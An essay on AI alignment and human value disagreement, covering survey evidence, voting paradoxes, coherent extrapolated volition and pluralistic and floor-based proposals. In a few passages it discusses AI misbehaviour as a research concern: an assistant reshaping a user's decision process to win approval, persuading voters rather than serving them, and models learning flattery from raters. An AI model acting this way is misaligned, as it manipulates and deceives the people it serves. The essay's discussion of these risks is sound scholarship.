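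People with incompatible reasons can still agree on what to do. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights in the 1940s, recounted how people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. MacIntyre's supporters can answer that such an agreement lasts only until two of the rights conflict and a judge needs the reasons to decide between them. That is probably true when free speech conflicts with religious feeling. The smallpox campaign never had this difficulty, because people didn't have to agree on why children shouldn't die in order to work together to prevent it.

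### Which humans, and which values

The objection appears in its simplest form in *How can you align AI with humans*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. The questioner points out that a few people want humanity wiped out and that some religions discourage pleasure, so neither survival nor happiness is a universal goal. The main reply was that the hardest technical problem is aligning a very capable AI with anyone at all. The questioner then asked whether researchers would be happy aligning it with Vladimir Putin or Kim Jong Un, and another reader suggested that, on this view, alignment with any human would be a triumph compared with doom. Putting the technical problem first may be sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection.

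Geoffrey Miller's *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, from September 2022, illustrates the point with a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The grandparent may want to walk alone at night while the mother wants the door locked, and the robot cannot please both. Miller describes a similar problem for an AI that advises an army platoon, whose commander, sergeants and ordinary soldiers differ in their careers, families and appetite for risk. He concludes that if people are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual, it will be very hard to align an AI with humans in general.

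The best reply in the thread came from a commenter called Charlie, who thinks it fine for an AI that runs traffic lights to serve whoever bought it. Charlie worries more about a system powerful enough to shape the whole future, but argues that even this could have an acceptable aim, because some improvements, such as saving people who are dying of cancer, would please almost everyone. Charlie thinks the AI should leave aside wishes that will always conflict with other people's, such as the wish to dominate others, and do the good that is possible. This proposal requires people to agree on particular improvements, which is much less than agreeing on a whole set of values.

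Miller accepts this in principle but doubts that much agreement exists in practice. For example, he thinks billions of people believe that death is natural and good, and that they might regard an AI that invented medicine to reverse ageing as evil. In another reply, though, he mentions evidence that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade.

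Someone who thinks ageing is natural can refuse the treatment and loses little if others accept it, unless they also care what other people do with their lives. Charlie's proposal is difficult because people do have preferences about how others live. Few have them about a stranger's chemotherapy, but many do about blasphemy. So how much an AI could do with almost universal approval depends on the issue, and Miller's examples don't show that it could do only a little.

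Part of the dispute is about what "human values" means. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has criticised a common argument that humans share a set of "human values", that it would be catastrophic if AIs lacked them, and that they are such a narrow target that instilling them in AIs will take engineers exceptional effort. Barnett distinguishes three meanings of the phrase and thinks each makes one of these claims false.

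"Human values" could mean each person's own objectives, such as wealth, status and happiness for themselves and their family, which people don't share. Nearly everyone who was alive a hundred years ago is dead, so in this sense almost all the human values of that time have disappeared. Humanity as a whole would have no values of this kind, so it could not fail to achieve them, though individuals could still end up with less than they might have had, like the players in the public goods game. Barnett's description also makes people's objectives seem further apart than they often are. If Alice wants Alice to live and Bob wants Bob to live, they have different objectives, but neither wants a missile to hit their street.

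The phrase could also mean the rules that let people live together, such as those against murder, theft and assault. People do share these rules, but Barnett doubts that they are a narrow target, because even aliens might work out that stealing is wrong. A commenter objected that such rules protect only those who count as persons. People who commit atrocities have usually decided that their victims don't count, and nobody has ever applied "do not murder" to animals. Barnett replied that AIs will learn from human data and work within human institutions, so they will probably inherit human legal concepts. He argued that the target is broad, but did not claim that AIs are certain to hit it.

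The claim that humans fail collectively is strongest in this second sense, because nearly every government that starts a war has accepted a rule against doing so.

Finally, "human values" could mean culture, including the languages, tastes and customs that distinguish societies. Barnett sees no reason to call a change in these catastrophic unless it also damages laws and institutions. Of his meanings, culture is the closest to a value tradition, and he dismisses such changes too quickly. A devout couple whose grandchildren all abandon the faith may feel that they have lost what mattered most, although nobody has been hurt. Their neighbours may think the grandchildren are better off. It is hard to say whether such a change is a catastrophe without taking a side.

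### What surveys and ethnographies show

The best evidence that values are moving apart comes from the World Values Survey. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 questions about values asked in every wave, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average. Then they measured how widely the averages spread in each wave. The spread tended to grow over time for 27 of the 40 questions.

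The spread grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, it increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When interviewers first asked about obedience, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called it important. In the latest survey, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On divorce, where higher numbers mean more justifiable, Australia's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74, and Pakistan's only from 0.10 to 0.15.

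Most of the clear increases came in the first five waves, and the spread has since levelled off. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, so the increases don't show that humanity is diverging in general. The gap may partly reflect countries moving in the same direction at different speeds. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis by the political scientist Christian Welzel in which values favouring individual freedom rose in almost every nation sampled, and fastest in knowledge economies. Jackson and Medvedev, however, found little change in the averages for Asia and Africa on the questions that diverged most. Slower countries may catch up if all are moving the same way, but Pakistan has moved the other way on obedience.

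National averages are also a crude measure of traditions. *Cultural values and digital gap* uses a map, based on surveys of this kind, that sorts the world's countries into eight cultural groups, including one called African-Islamic. A single average for South Korea combines Christians, Buddhists and people with no religion, who live side by side in Seoul.

Other studies find considerable agreement. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people rank ten broad values, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54. The average rankings were similar almost everywhere. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest, power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest, and security, conformity, achievement and hedonism fell in between. Schwartz and Bardi also acknowledge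 "striking differences in the value priorities of groups", so the agreement is about the general order.

In this scheme, benevolence means care for the people one deals with regularly, and universalism means concern for all people and for nature. The high rank of universalism suggests that people's professed concern for the whole world is at least partly sincere. But benevolence ranks just as high, and someone who sincerely holds both values may still favour their family when the two conflict.

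In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues published a study of 60 societies, most of them small and traditional. They searched ethnographers' descriptions for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping one's family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

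The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The questions that diverged most in the World Values Survey concern sex, death and family authority, on which people are known to differ. Curry's team recorded whether people thought a behaviour was good, not how they ranked it against others. Some societies' records didn't mention all seven behaviours. Much of what people praised was cooperation within a group, so if two neighbouring peoples both admire loyalty and courage, those shared values may help them fight each other.

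### The same values in a different order

People who agree on a list of values can still disagree about nearly every decision, because most decisions advance some values at the expense of others. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. People's choices depend on how important each value is to them compared with the others.

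Suppose two traditions both value order and freedom. One gives order a weight of 0.8 and freedom 0.2, and the other does the reverse. The table shows how each tradition would score four policies, which are rated from 0 to 10 on how much order and how much freedom they provide.

| Policy | Order | Freedom | Score for the tradition that puts order first | Score for the tradition that puts freedom first |
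|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Strict law | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Loose law | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Reformed law | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Followers of both traditions would all agree in a survey that order and freedom are important. They still have a value conflict over the strict and loose laws, because each side's favourite is the other's worst outcome. But both sides prefer the reformed law to the present one, so if each holds out for its favourite and the present law stays in force, they also have a coordination failure.

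MacIntyre might deny that a tradition's commitments can be reduced to weights. The example works without weights as long as each tradition can rank the four laws by its own standards, and nobody has to compare scores across the two columns.

### Whether people would agree after reflection

Some disagreement comes from ignorance, haste or propaganda, so it might disappear if people knew more and thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition relies heavily on that happening. Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's own reasons for fearing AI and asks whether people would converge.

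Yudkowsky argues that a very powerful agent could ruin the future if its goals were even slightly wrong. If it lacked the human dislike of boredom, for instance, it might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with that future, or with one in which people live in pleasant simulations. If they still thought so after ideal reflection, their goals would be as bad by Yudkowsky's standards as those of a misaligned machine.

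He borrows a railway comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several lines share track through the middle of a city, so a passenger there can take any of them, but further out they go to opposite ends of the region. In the same way, utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all say that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but their ideal universes would have hardly anything in common. Even two groups of utilitarians who agree about a great deal today, those who want the most happiness and those who want the least suffering, would disagree about whether an empty universe is a disaster.

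Selfishness is another reason to doubt that people's values would converge. If Bob mainly wants good things for Bob, and Sally for Sally, more information will not necessarily make them want the same things. Carlsmith calls reliable convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", though he doesn't claim it is false. Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and he thinks very many people, even with total power, would create a far better future than a misaligned AI would.

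No existing data show whether reflection would bring the traditions to agree. The values of rich Western countries have moved away from those of other countries, but getting richer is not the same as reflecting. An experiment would need an agreed method of reflection, and if MacIntyre is right, the traditions would disagree about the method too.

Carlsmith also asks why it should matter what people would want for the whole universe. Humans have never had identical goals. They live together partly through shared norms, and partly because laws, rivals and limited power prevent anyone from imposing an ideal on everyone else. Values that diverge after reflection are therefore most dangerous if one agent can act without those limits. This divergence is a serious objection to building an AI to run the world on a single set of values, but it matters little for an AI that helps with limited tasks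 such as preparing a tax return.

Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this. AI might upset the present balance of power, and a world with several powerful AIs could still be terrible for people if none of the AIs cared about them.

### A test for separating the two

One way to tell value conflict from coordination failure is to take a specific outcome that people could reach together and ask whether every tradition, by its own standards, would prefer it to the one people have or are heading for. If every tradition would and the world still doesn't get there, that is a coordination failure, however much the traditions disagree about other things. If every available alternative is worse than the present by some tradition's standards, that is a value conflict, and humanity has not failed to act on a shared value.

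The alternative has to be specific, because each side can accept "peace" while imagining it on its own terms. The test also requires some judgement about who speaks for a tradition and which groups are too small to count. If a single dissenter were enough, every disaster could count as a value conflict, because a few people want humanity to die out. If a group rejects an alternative only because it has its facts wrong, the disagreement is about facts rather than values.

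Nuclear war is the clearest case. If the great powers stumbled into an all-out nuclear war, it would be a failure by the standards of almost every tradition, because it would be worse than a continuation of the present uneasy peace. Catholic just-war teaching forbids the deliberate killing of civilians, classical Islamic law protects women and children in war, and a nationalist who cares about only one country would expect the war to destroy it. In January 2022 the governments of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. There are exceptions, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995 and had tried to obtain nuclear weapons.

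Whether people's values conflict over nuclear war depends on the alternative being considered. During the Cold War, some people in the West said they would rather risk nuclear war than live under communism, so the choice between war and surrender involved a value conflict. The choice to abolish nuclear weapons is less clear, because pacifists and supporters of deterrence disagree both about whether it is ever right to threaten mass killing and about whether the world would be safer without the weapons, which is partly a factual question.

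The traditions largely agree that the world should do more about climate change. In 2015, an encyclical by Pope Francis and a declaration by a group of Islamic scholars in Istanbul both called for rapid cuts in emissions. This agreement, along with survey majorities for stronger action in most countries, suggests that the gap between present policies and somewhat stronger ones is mainly a coordination failure.

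How much stronger climate policies should be is partly a question of values, and even economists disagree about it. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern discounted the welfare of future people by 0.1% a year, only because they live later. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%. Over a century, a harm keeps about 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and about 23% at Nordhaus's, so Stern recommended much faster emissions cuts. But both wanted countries to put a rising price on carbon, and most of the world's emissions still have no such price. People also disagree about whether to divide the cost by present emissions, past emissions or wealth, and each rule has supporters who think it fair. These disputes make agreement harder to reach, but nearly all sides would still prefer a large range of policies to the present ones.

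Laws on religion mostly fail the test. The Pew Research Center counted 79 countries and territories with laws against blasphemy in 2019, and 22 with laws against abandoning one's religion. A liberal regards the freedom to leave a religion as a basic right, while a traditional jurist who thinks the state must punish apostasy regards it as a serious wrong to the community. Each would consider the other's law worse than the present mixture, and a halfway law, such as a small fine for apostasy, would offend both. The lack of a single world law on religion is therefore not evidence that humanity is bad at pursuing its goals.

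People within the same tradition also disagree. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because the text included a right to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended that right and quoted the Quran in support.

People who cannot agree on a law may still agree on a truce. After the Thirty Years' War had killed several million people, Catholic and Protestant rulers in Germany accepted a settlement in 1648 that limited how far any of them could impose a faith. Most still thought the other side was wrong about God, but they preferred the settlement to more war. So a religious war can be a coordination failure even when the two sides' values conflict.

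A truce between states is hardest on people who want to leave the faith of the country they live in. These people can now ask a chatbot for advice, and any answer, including a refusal, will suit one tradition better than another.

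## Whether conflicting values can give an AI a single goal

Whoever builds that chatbot has to decide what its answers should aim at. Many alignment researchers leave this decision to someone else. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers about aligning AI with values. They judged that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the AI should follow. These judgements are rough, because two readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values.

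Some pessimists think no single goal could represent people who want incompatible things. The best support for this view comes from the mathematics of voting.

### Three groups and three policies

Suppose three groups of equal size have to decide on climate policy. Environmentalists want a carbon tax and would settle for subsidies. Motorists want subsidies but would rather have no policy than a tax. Budget hawks want no policy but prefer a tax to subsidies because a tax raises money.

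| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists | Carbon tax | Subsidies | No policy |
| Motorists | Subsidies | No policy | Carbon tax |
| Budget hawks | No policy | Carbon tax | Subsidies |

Each ranking makes sense, but two of the three groups prefer the tax to subsidies, two prefer subsidies to no policy, and two prefer no policy to the tax. Whatever the country does, a majority would rather have something else. Nicolas de Condorcet, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names as an 18th-century pioneer, discovered majority cycles of this kind.

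An AI that always switched to whatever a majority preferred would never stop switching. If it held two votes and then stopped, the result would depend on their order. If the first vote were between the tax and subsidies, the tax would win and then lose to no policy. If the first vote were between subsidies and no policy, subsidies would win and then lose to the tax.

A cycle can also make a country look weak-willed, because it can lead the country to reverse a policy without anyone changing their mind. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, but public opinion and party leaders both changed in those years, so a cycle may not have been the cause.

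If each group chose its ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle, or about 6%. Real rankings aren't random. The economist Duncan Black showed that majorities don't cycle if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. People who disagree only about how high a tax should be, for example, can disagree bitterly without producing a cycle. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no such line exists for Condorcet's example. In the climate example, if subsidies lie between no policy and a tax, the budget hawks rank the middle option last.

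### Three judges

Majorities can also contradict themselves when they reason. For example, three judges might have to decide whether a builder owes a client damages. All three agree that the builder is liable only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Builder broke it? | Builder liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
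| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities hold that there was a contract, that the builder broke it, and that the builder is not liable. The outcome therefore depends on which of two respectable procedures the court uses. The builder pays if the judges vote only on the two premises, but not if they vote only on the verdict.

The post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises Philip Pettit's work on this paradox. It also summarises List and Pettit's proof that no rule can always avoid such contradictions if it answers every question and treats all members and all questions alike.

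Developers could run into the paradox by asking people about one moral question at a time. One majority might say that adults should be allowed to do anything that harms nobody else, another that a certain practice harms nobody else, and a third that an AI should discourage that practice. A model that learned all three majority views would learn a contradiction, even if no individual held all three.

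### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer voting rule cannot remove all these difficulties. His theorem is about rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out the conditions one might want such a rule to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
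- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts that option higher.
- No one person's preferences always settle the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- The result is always an ordering, never a cycle.

With at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting can produce a cycle. A rule that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second avoids cycles, but it lets a third option affect how the group ranks the other two. In the climate example, every policy gets three points under this rule. If the budget hawks move the tax ahead of no policy, the tax rises to four points and beats subsidies, although no group has changed how it ranks the tax against subsidies.

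The theorem is a serious obstacle to an AI that would rank every possible future on everyone's behalf, using only each person's own ranking. But rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the groups instead score the policies from 0 to 10.

| | Carbon tax | Subsidies | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Motorists | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Budget hawks | 6 | 5 | 10 |
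| Total | 16 | 23 | 16 |

Subsidies win. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover this method, because it uses information that rankings don't contain. But using it requires a reason to treat one group's 10 as equal to another's. If the budget hawks care three times as much as the others, their scores become 18, 15 and 30, and the option of having no policy wins by 36 points to 33. Nobody knows how to measure reliably how much each group cares, and every group has a reason to exaggerate.

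An AI may not need a complete ranking. Arrow's conditions require a rule to respect unanimous preferences, and sometimes those are enough to act on. Followers of two traditions may disagree about whether a law should be strict or loose but all prefer the same reform to the present law. An AI could help them get that reform without ranking the strict law against the loose one. Real disagreements also don't take every possible form, so a constitution that would fail under some imaginable set of preferences can work for centuries with the preferences people actually have.

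The theorem rules out a perfect method of combining rankings, but some acceptable compromises may still be possible. The main proposals for what an AI should aim at either use information other than rankings or settle fewer disagreements.

### Serving one principal

One option is to aim only for intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its user wants, instead of trying to represent humanity. A tax assistant, for example, can fill in a form without resolving disagreements between the world's religions.

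*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) supports research on getting AI to follow intentions instead of literal instructions, which can go wrong as King Midas's wish did. But a principal may be misinformed or want to hurt someone, and a very fast system will face choices that its principal has formed no intention about. Following revealed preferences would not solve this, because the AI would learn from the choices of addicts, from people's wishes to control their neighbours' private lives, and from the modest hopes of people who have got used to having little.

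Many systems also affect people other than their principals, the people who delegate work to them. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, and that it is more useful to ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. LaCroix draws on the economic problem of getting an agent to act in its principal's interests. With AI, the system's formal objective may be a poor substitute for what the principal wants, or the principal may be unable to check what the system does. Even without either problem, the system may serve some people to the detriment of others.

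LaCroix's example is software police use to predict crime. It learns from biased records of past arrests, and the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. Such software could be well aligned for a police chief who wants more arrests and badly aligned for a resident who keeps getting stopped. Both descriptions would be true, and a better theory of "human values" would not show either to be mistaken.

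If alignment is always relative to someone, a designer doesn't need one target for all of humanity. But somebody still has to decide whose interests count. LaCroix wants institutions to do this, to keep adjusting objectives, and to let affected communities contest them. That is only mildly reassuring to anyone who doubts that people can act together. LaCroix also treats an AI's objectives as something people program. This understates the problem, because developers choose how to train a model but not the result.

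Even a single principal may want conflicting things. *The self-unalignment problem*, by Kulveit and Hadshar, considers an AI that serves only the decision a person reaches from competing wishes. If a user asks for help to be more productive at work, the AI might make the user care less about friends, sport and art, because they compete with work for the user's attention. A capable system might also learn how the user reaches decisions and change that process to win more approval. In a country, an AI that served whoever won elections would neglect the losers, and persuading voters might be easier for it than satisfying them.

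An AI could try to serve the competing wishes directly by finding a better bargain between them. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch, which shows that an AI that efficiently serves parties with different beliefs will tend over time to give priority to whichever party's beliefs best predict what the AI observes. Kulveit and Hadshar find this somewhat cruel. For example, a religious community that spent its time on prayer instead of forecasting could gradually lose influence over what the AI does.

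A third approach is to have the AI learn a model of the whole person and then give that model more time and computing power to think. But some values are harder to compute than others, and nobody knows whether they would all keep their relative importance. The result might depend more on the computation than on what the person originally wanted.

### Extrapolating what everyone would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) attempts to deal with conflicting values both within individuals and across humanity. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. An AI could take on harder questions of the same kind, such as what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wished to be, and had matured further alongside other people. It would do this for all of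 humanity, using detailed models of people's minds, and act only where the extrapolated wishes agreed.

The AI would be more cautious about an extrapolation if the result was unpredictable, contradicted itself, or would be very hard to explain to the person as they are today. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the whole extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

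This method uses the strength of people's wishes, so Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to it. But it has the same problem as the climate scores, because someone has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes what an AI should do when people's wishes only partly agree. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, but they would want different pizza toppings. So the AI should protect them from the machine and let them choose their own pizza. If their wishes seem to agree on nothing, the programmers have probably defined extrapolation badly. The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's advice that when extrapolation could lead to several results, the AI should keep acceptable options open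 rather than choose between them.

Leaving disagreements alone works well for matters of taste, such as pizza, but it favours whoever already has power when the disagreement is about laws on leaving a religion. If extrapolated humanity were split on whether a state may punish apostates, an AI that stayed out of the dispute would let states that already punish them continue.

The programmers could instead let conflicting wishes bargain, but then the result would depend heavily on what happens if the bargaining fails. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament for weighing rival ethical theories, in which each member would have a random chance of becoming dictator if they couldn't agree. Thomas Cederborg noticed a serious flaw in this. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and a future on their terms would be 100 times as bad for the others as the best future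 would be good. For the other 99%, picking a dictator at random is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise not to harm them. In a note that Arbital dates to 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point.

Arbital also advises against using coherent extrapolated volition for the first very capable AI. It recommends giving that system a limited task, and says people could agree in advance to attempt the extrapolation later. So even the main advocate of coherent extrapolated volition doesn't propose it as a goal for the systems developers are building now.

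### Principles that rivals could accept

Gabriel thinks designers should stop looking for the correct moral theory. Even if someone found it, they could not persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on reasonable people who disagreed. The American philosopher John Rawls faced the same difficulty when he considered how a state should be run, and Gabriel applies his answers to AI.

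People can support the same rule for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person may favour human rights because human life is sacred, and another because they have a good record of preventing misery. The agreement on rights that Maritain described was an overlapping consensus. Gabriel thinks that aligning AI with human rights has much to recommend it, provided a worldwide consensus on those rights exists.

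The most widely accepted rules give an AI the least guidance. Rights against violence have broad support but mostly specify what an AI must not do. Rights to food, health care and education would specify more of what it should do, but fewer people support them in practice.

People may also agree on words but not on what they mean. Gabriel discusses a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics. The review found that the documents were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles meant and whom they applied to. Companies and industry bodies had written more of the documents than any other kind of author, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had little part in the debate. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

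Rawls's other idea was to ask what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. This replaces people's actual opinions with a thought experiment. Gabriel expects that they would probably want AI to be safe, and that they might also want humans to be able to control it and might insist that it help the worst-off most.

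They would presumably also want the freedom to leave a religion, since any of them might turn out to be a convert. A traditional jurist can reply that someone who has forgotten God's law is not qualified to choose good laws. Gabriel's method starts from the premise that people are free and equal, and people whose tradition rejects that premise have little reason to accept the result. MacIntyre would probably say that this method again presents liberalism as neutral.

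Voting would give people an actual say, and Gabriel argues that it could make principles for AI legitimate in a way that an imagined agreement cannot. But somebody must first decide who votes and whether they vote as individuals or as states, and the vote could run into the paradoxes described by Condorcet and Arrow. Gabriel follows the economist Amartya Sen in expecting no perfect procedure, and treats designing a workable one as an art.

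### Several answers, or negotiated standards

An AI could also do without a single set of answers. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of pluralistic alignment. An Overton-pluralistic model presents a range of reasonable answers. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Kazeev and Phan (2026) summarise these forms in *Position* before criticising the approach.

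Suppose 70% of people in a town think a son should care for his elderly father at home, and 30% think he should find a good nursing home. If the son asks for advice, an Overton-pluralistic model describes both views. A steerable model set to a Confucian perspective will probably recommend keeping his father at home. A distributional model has a 70% chance of recommending this and a 30% chance of recommending the nursing home, which is a sensible way to predict survey answers but a strange way to give advice.

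The three forms of pluralism still require somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, whether the father or the son gets to steer, and which population the model should match. Describing several views also isn't enough when a system has to act. Geoffrey Miller's household robot can explain both sides of the argument about a grandparent who wants to walk alone at night, but it still has to lock the door or leave it open.

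Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment researchers rely too heavily on preferences. Smart and colleagues describe them as questioning whether preferences adequately represent values, whether being rational means satisfying as many preferences as possible, and whether training on preference data makes an AI safe. Tan Zhi-Xuan's group would have the people affected by an AI negotiate standards for it to follow. Miller's family might agree that the robot opens the door during the day and wakes the mother at night, which may be nobody's first choice but is acceptable to all of them.

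Negotiation suits people who have to live together and can revisit the agreement. It works less well when some parties are much stronger or are excluded. A worldwide negotiation would also give governments the same reasons to hold out that they have had in climate talks. Kazeev and Phan add that a fair procedure can produce bad values if the participants hold them. In a village where every adult believes in beating children, the adults will probably negotiate an agreement that permits it.

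### A fixed floor with pluralism above it

Kazeev and Phan's argument, like the argument from human failure, starts from the gap between what people say they value and what they do. For example, people say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to reward flattery when they rate its answers. Kazeev and Phan conclude that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their behaviour.

They also cite surveys on corruption. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten respondents said it was common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. In a European survey, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. These answers show what people think is common, not what they approve of. But fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable.

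Kazeev and Phan attribute favouritism to people's circumstances rather than bad character. Where everyone expects officials to favour their friends, an honest applicant loses the job, so people adapt and thereby keep the system going. This resembles an assurance problem. An AI trained on local preferences would help people find a relative who could get them a job, which would strengthen an arrangement that many of them would like to escape.

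To avoid this, Kazeev and Phan want every AI to meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI should maximise competence, which means actually solving the user's problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so, and no amount of success justifies breaking them. An AI may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a satisfied customer. It also may not exaggerate a drug's benefits, even to get a patient to take it. This is stricter than coherent extrapolated volition, which would allow a kind lie if idealised humanity approved of it. If nothing within the limits would solve the problem, the AI can refuse.

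They leave a lot of room for pluralism above the floor. Language, manners and date formats should follow local custom. An AI should also adapt its advice when people differ over real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation, or independence against duty to one's family. In those cases they favour presenting the range of reasonable views. They reject adaptation that falls below the floor, such as treating bribes as acceptable because everyone nearby pays them.

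In practice, Kazeev and Phan settle for a floor of honesty that is higher than the surrounding society's but short of absolute, because customers will abandon an assistant that scolds them for asking for a sales pitch. If a law requires an AI to leave something out, as the European right to be forgotten does, they want it to omit as little as possible and to disclose the omission where that is legal. If a law requires the AI to state a falsehood and doesn't let it stay silent, the developer must either obey or leave the market.

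Kazeev and Phan also consider the objection that the floor only looks neutral and is really a set of post-Enlightenment Western values. They concede that any defence of it comes from within some tradition. But they argue that people can check each part of the floor without asking what a population prefers. People can see whether forecasts come true, whether plans work and whether officials apply a rule predictably, and researchers can compare the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities. Kazeev and Phan think no such check exists for values about, for example, the proper roles of men and women. They add that accurate information, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, so traditions with very different goals have reason to want them.

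This reply is convincing for much of what people mean by accuracy. An engineer who uses the wrong figures will build a bad bridge whether in Riyadh or Zurich. The reply is less convincing for questions that some traditions regard as factual but no benchmark can test, such as whether God forbids doctors to switch off life support. Lawfulness is even harder to defend as neutral. Kazeev and Phan understand it as applying rules predictably and uniformly, and a state could do that while punishing everyone who left its religion.

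The floor also permits some things that Kazeev and Phan want it to exclude. They object to AI that endorses hitting children, but corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. There, an AI could help a parent plan a smacking without breaking a law or lying. It would have to be accurate about the evidence of harm, but a parent who valued obedience above everything might go ahead anyway, and Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as competent help. The floor would need an addition to exclude this, perhaps a rule against hurting people, and traditions disagree about what such a rule should cover.

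Someone who values democracy may object that nobody voted for the floor. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that an AI "aligned to aggregate preference" is in practice aligned to whichever people a company paid to rate answers. They would publish the floor and the reasons for it, and let affected communities challenge it. This would be more open than what companies do now, though it would not give the floor a democratic mandate.

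When someone asks a chatbot about leaving the faith in a country that punishes apostasy, the floor settles part of the answer. The chatbot should state the law and the penalty correctly, and it shouldn't pretend that all religious scholars agree. It is less clear whether the chatbot should help the person hide their decision from the authorities. Kazeev and Phan say that respect for the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute, but they also don't want AI to help people evade legitimate courts. A liberal and a jurist who sits on a court that tries people for apostasy would disagree about whether that court is legitimate.

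## How human failures can enter an AI through its training

Developers have to train a chatbot to give the answer they want about that court, and much of the training material comes from people. Human failure could therefore help cause AI failure, even though it is a poor precedent. A model could learn what people do, what they approve of in the moment, or what they say they value, and these can be quite different within the same society.

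### What each stage of training passes on

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of web pages, books and computer code. This text records both what people do and what they say about it. The report of a fraud trial, for example, contains the fraudster's emails and the judge's opinion of them. A model that predicts both well has learned something about how to commit fraud and something about why people condemn it, but nothing at this stage trains it to act on the judge's values rather than the fraudster's.

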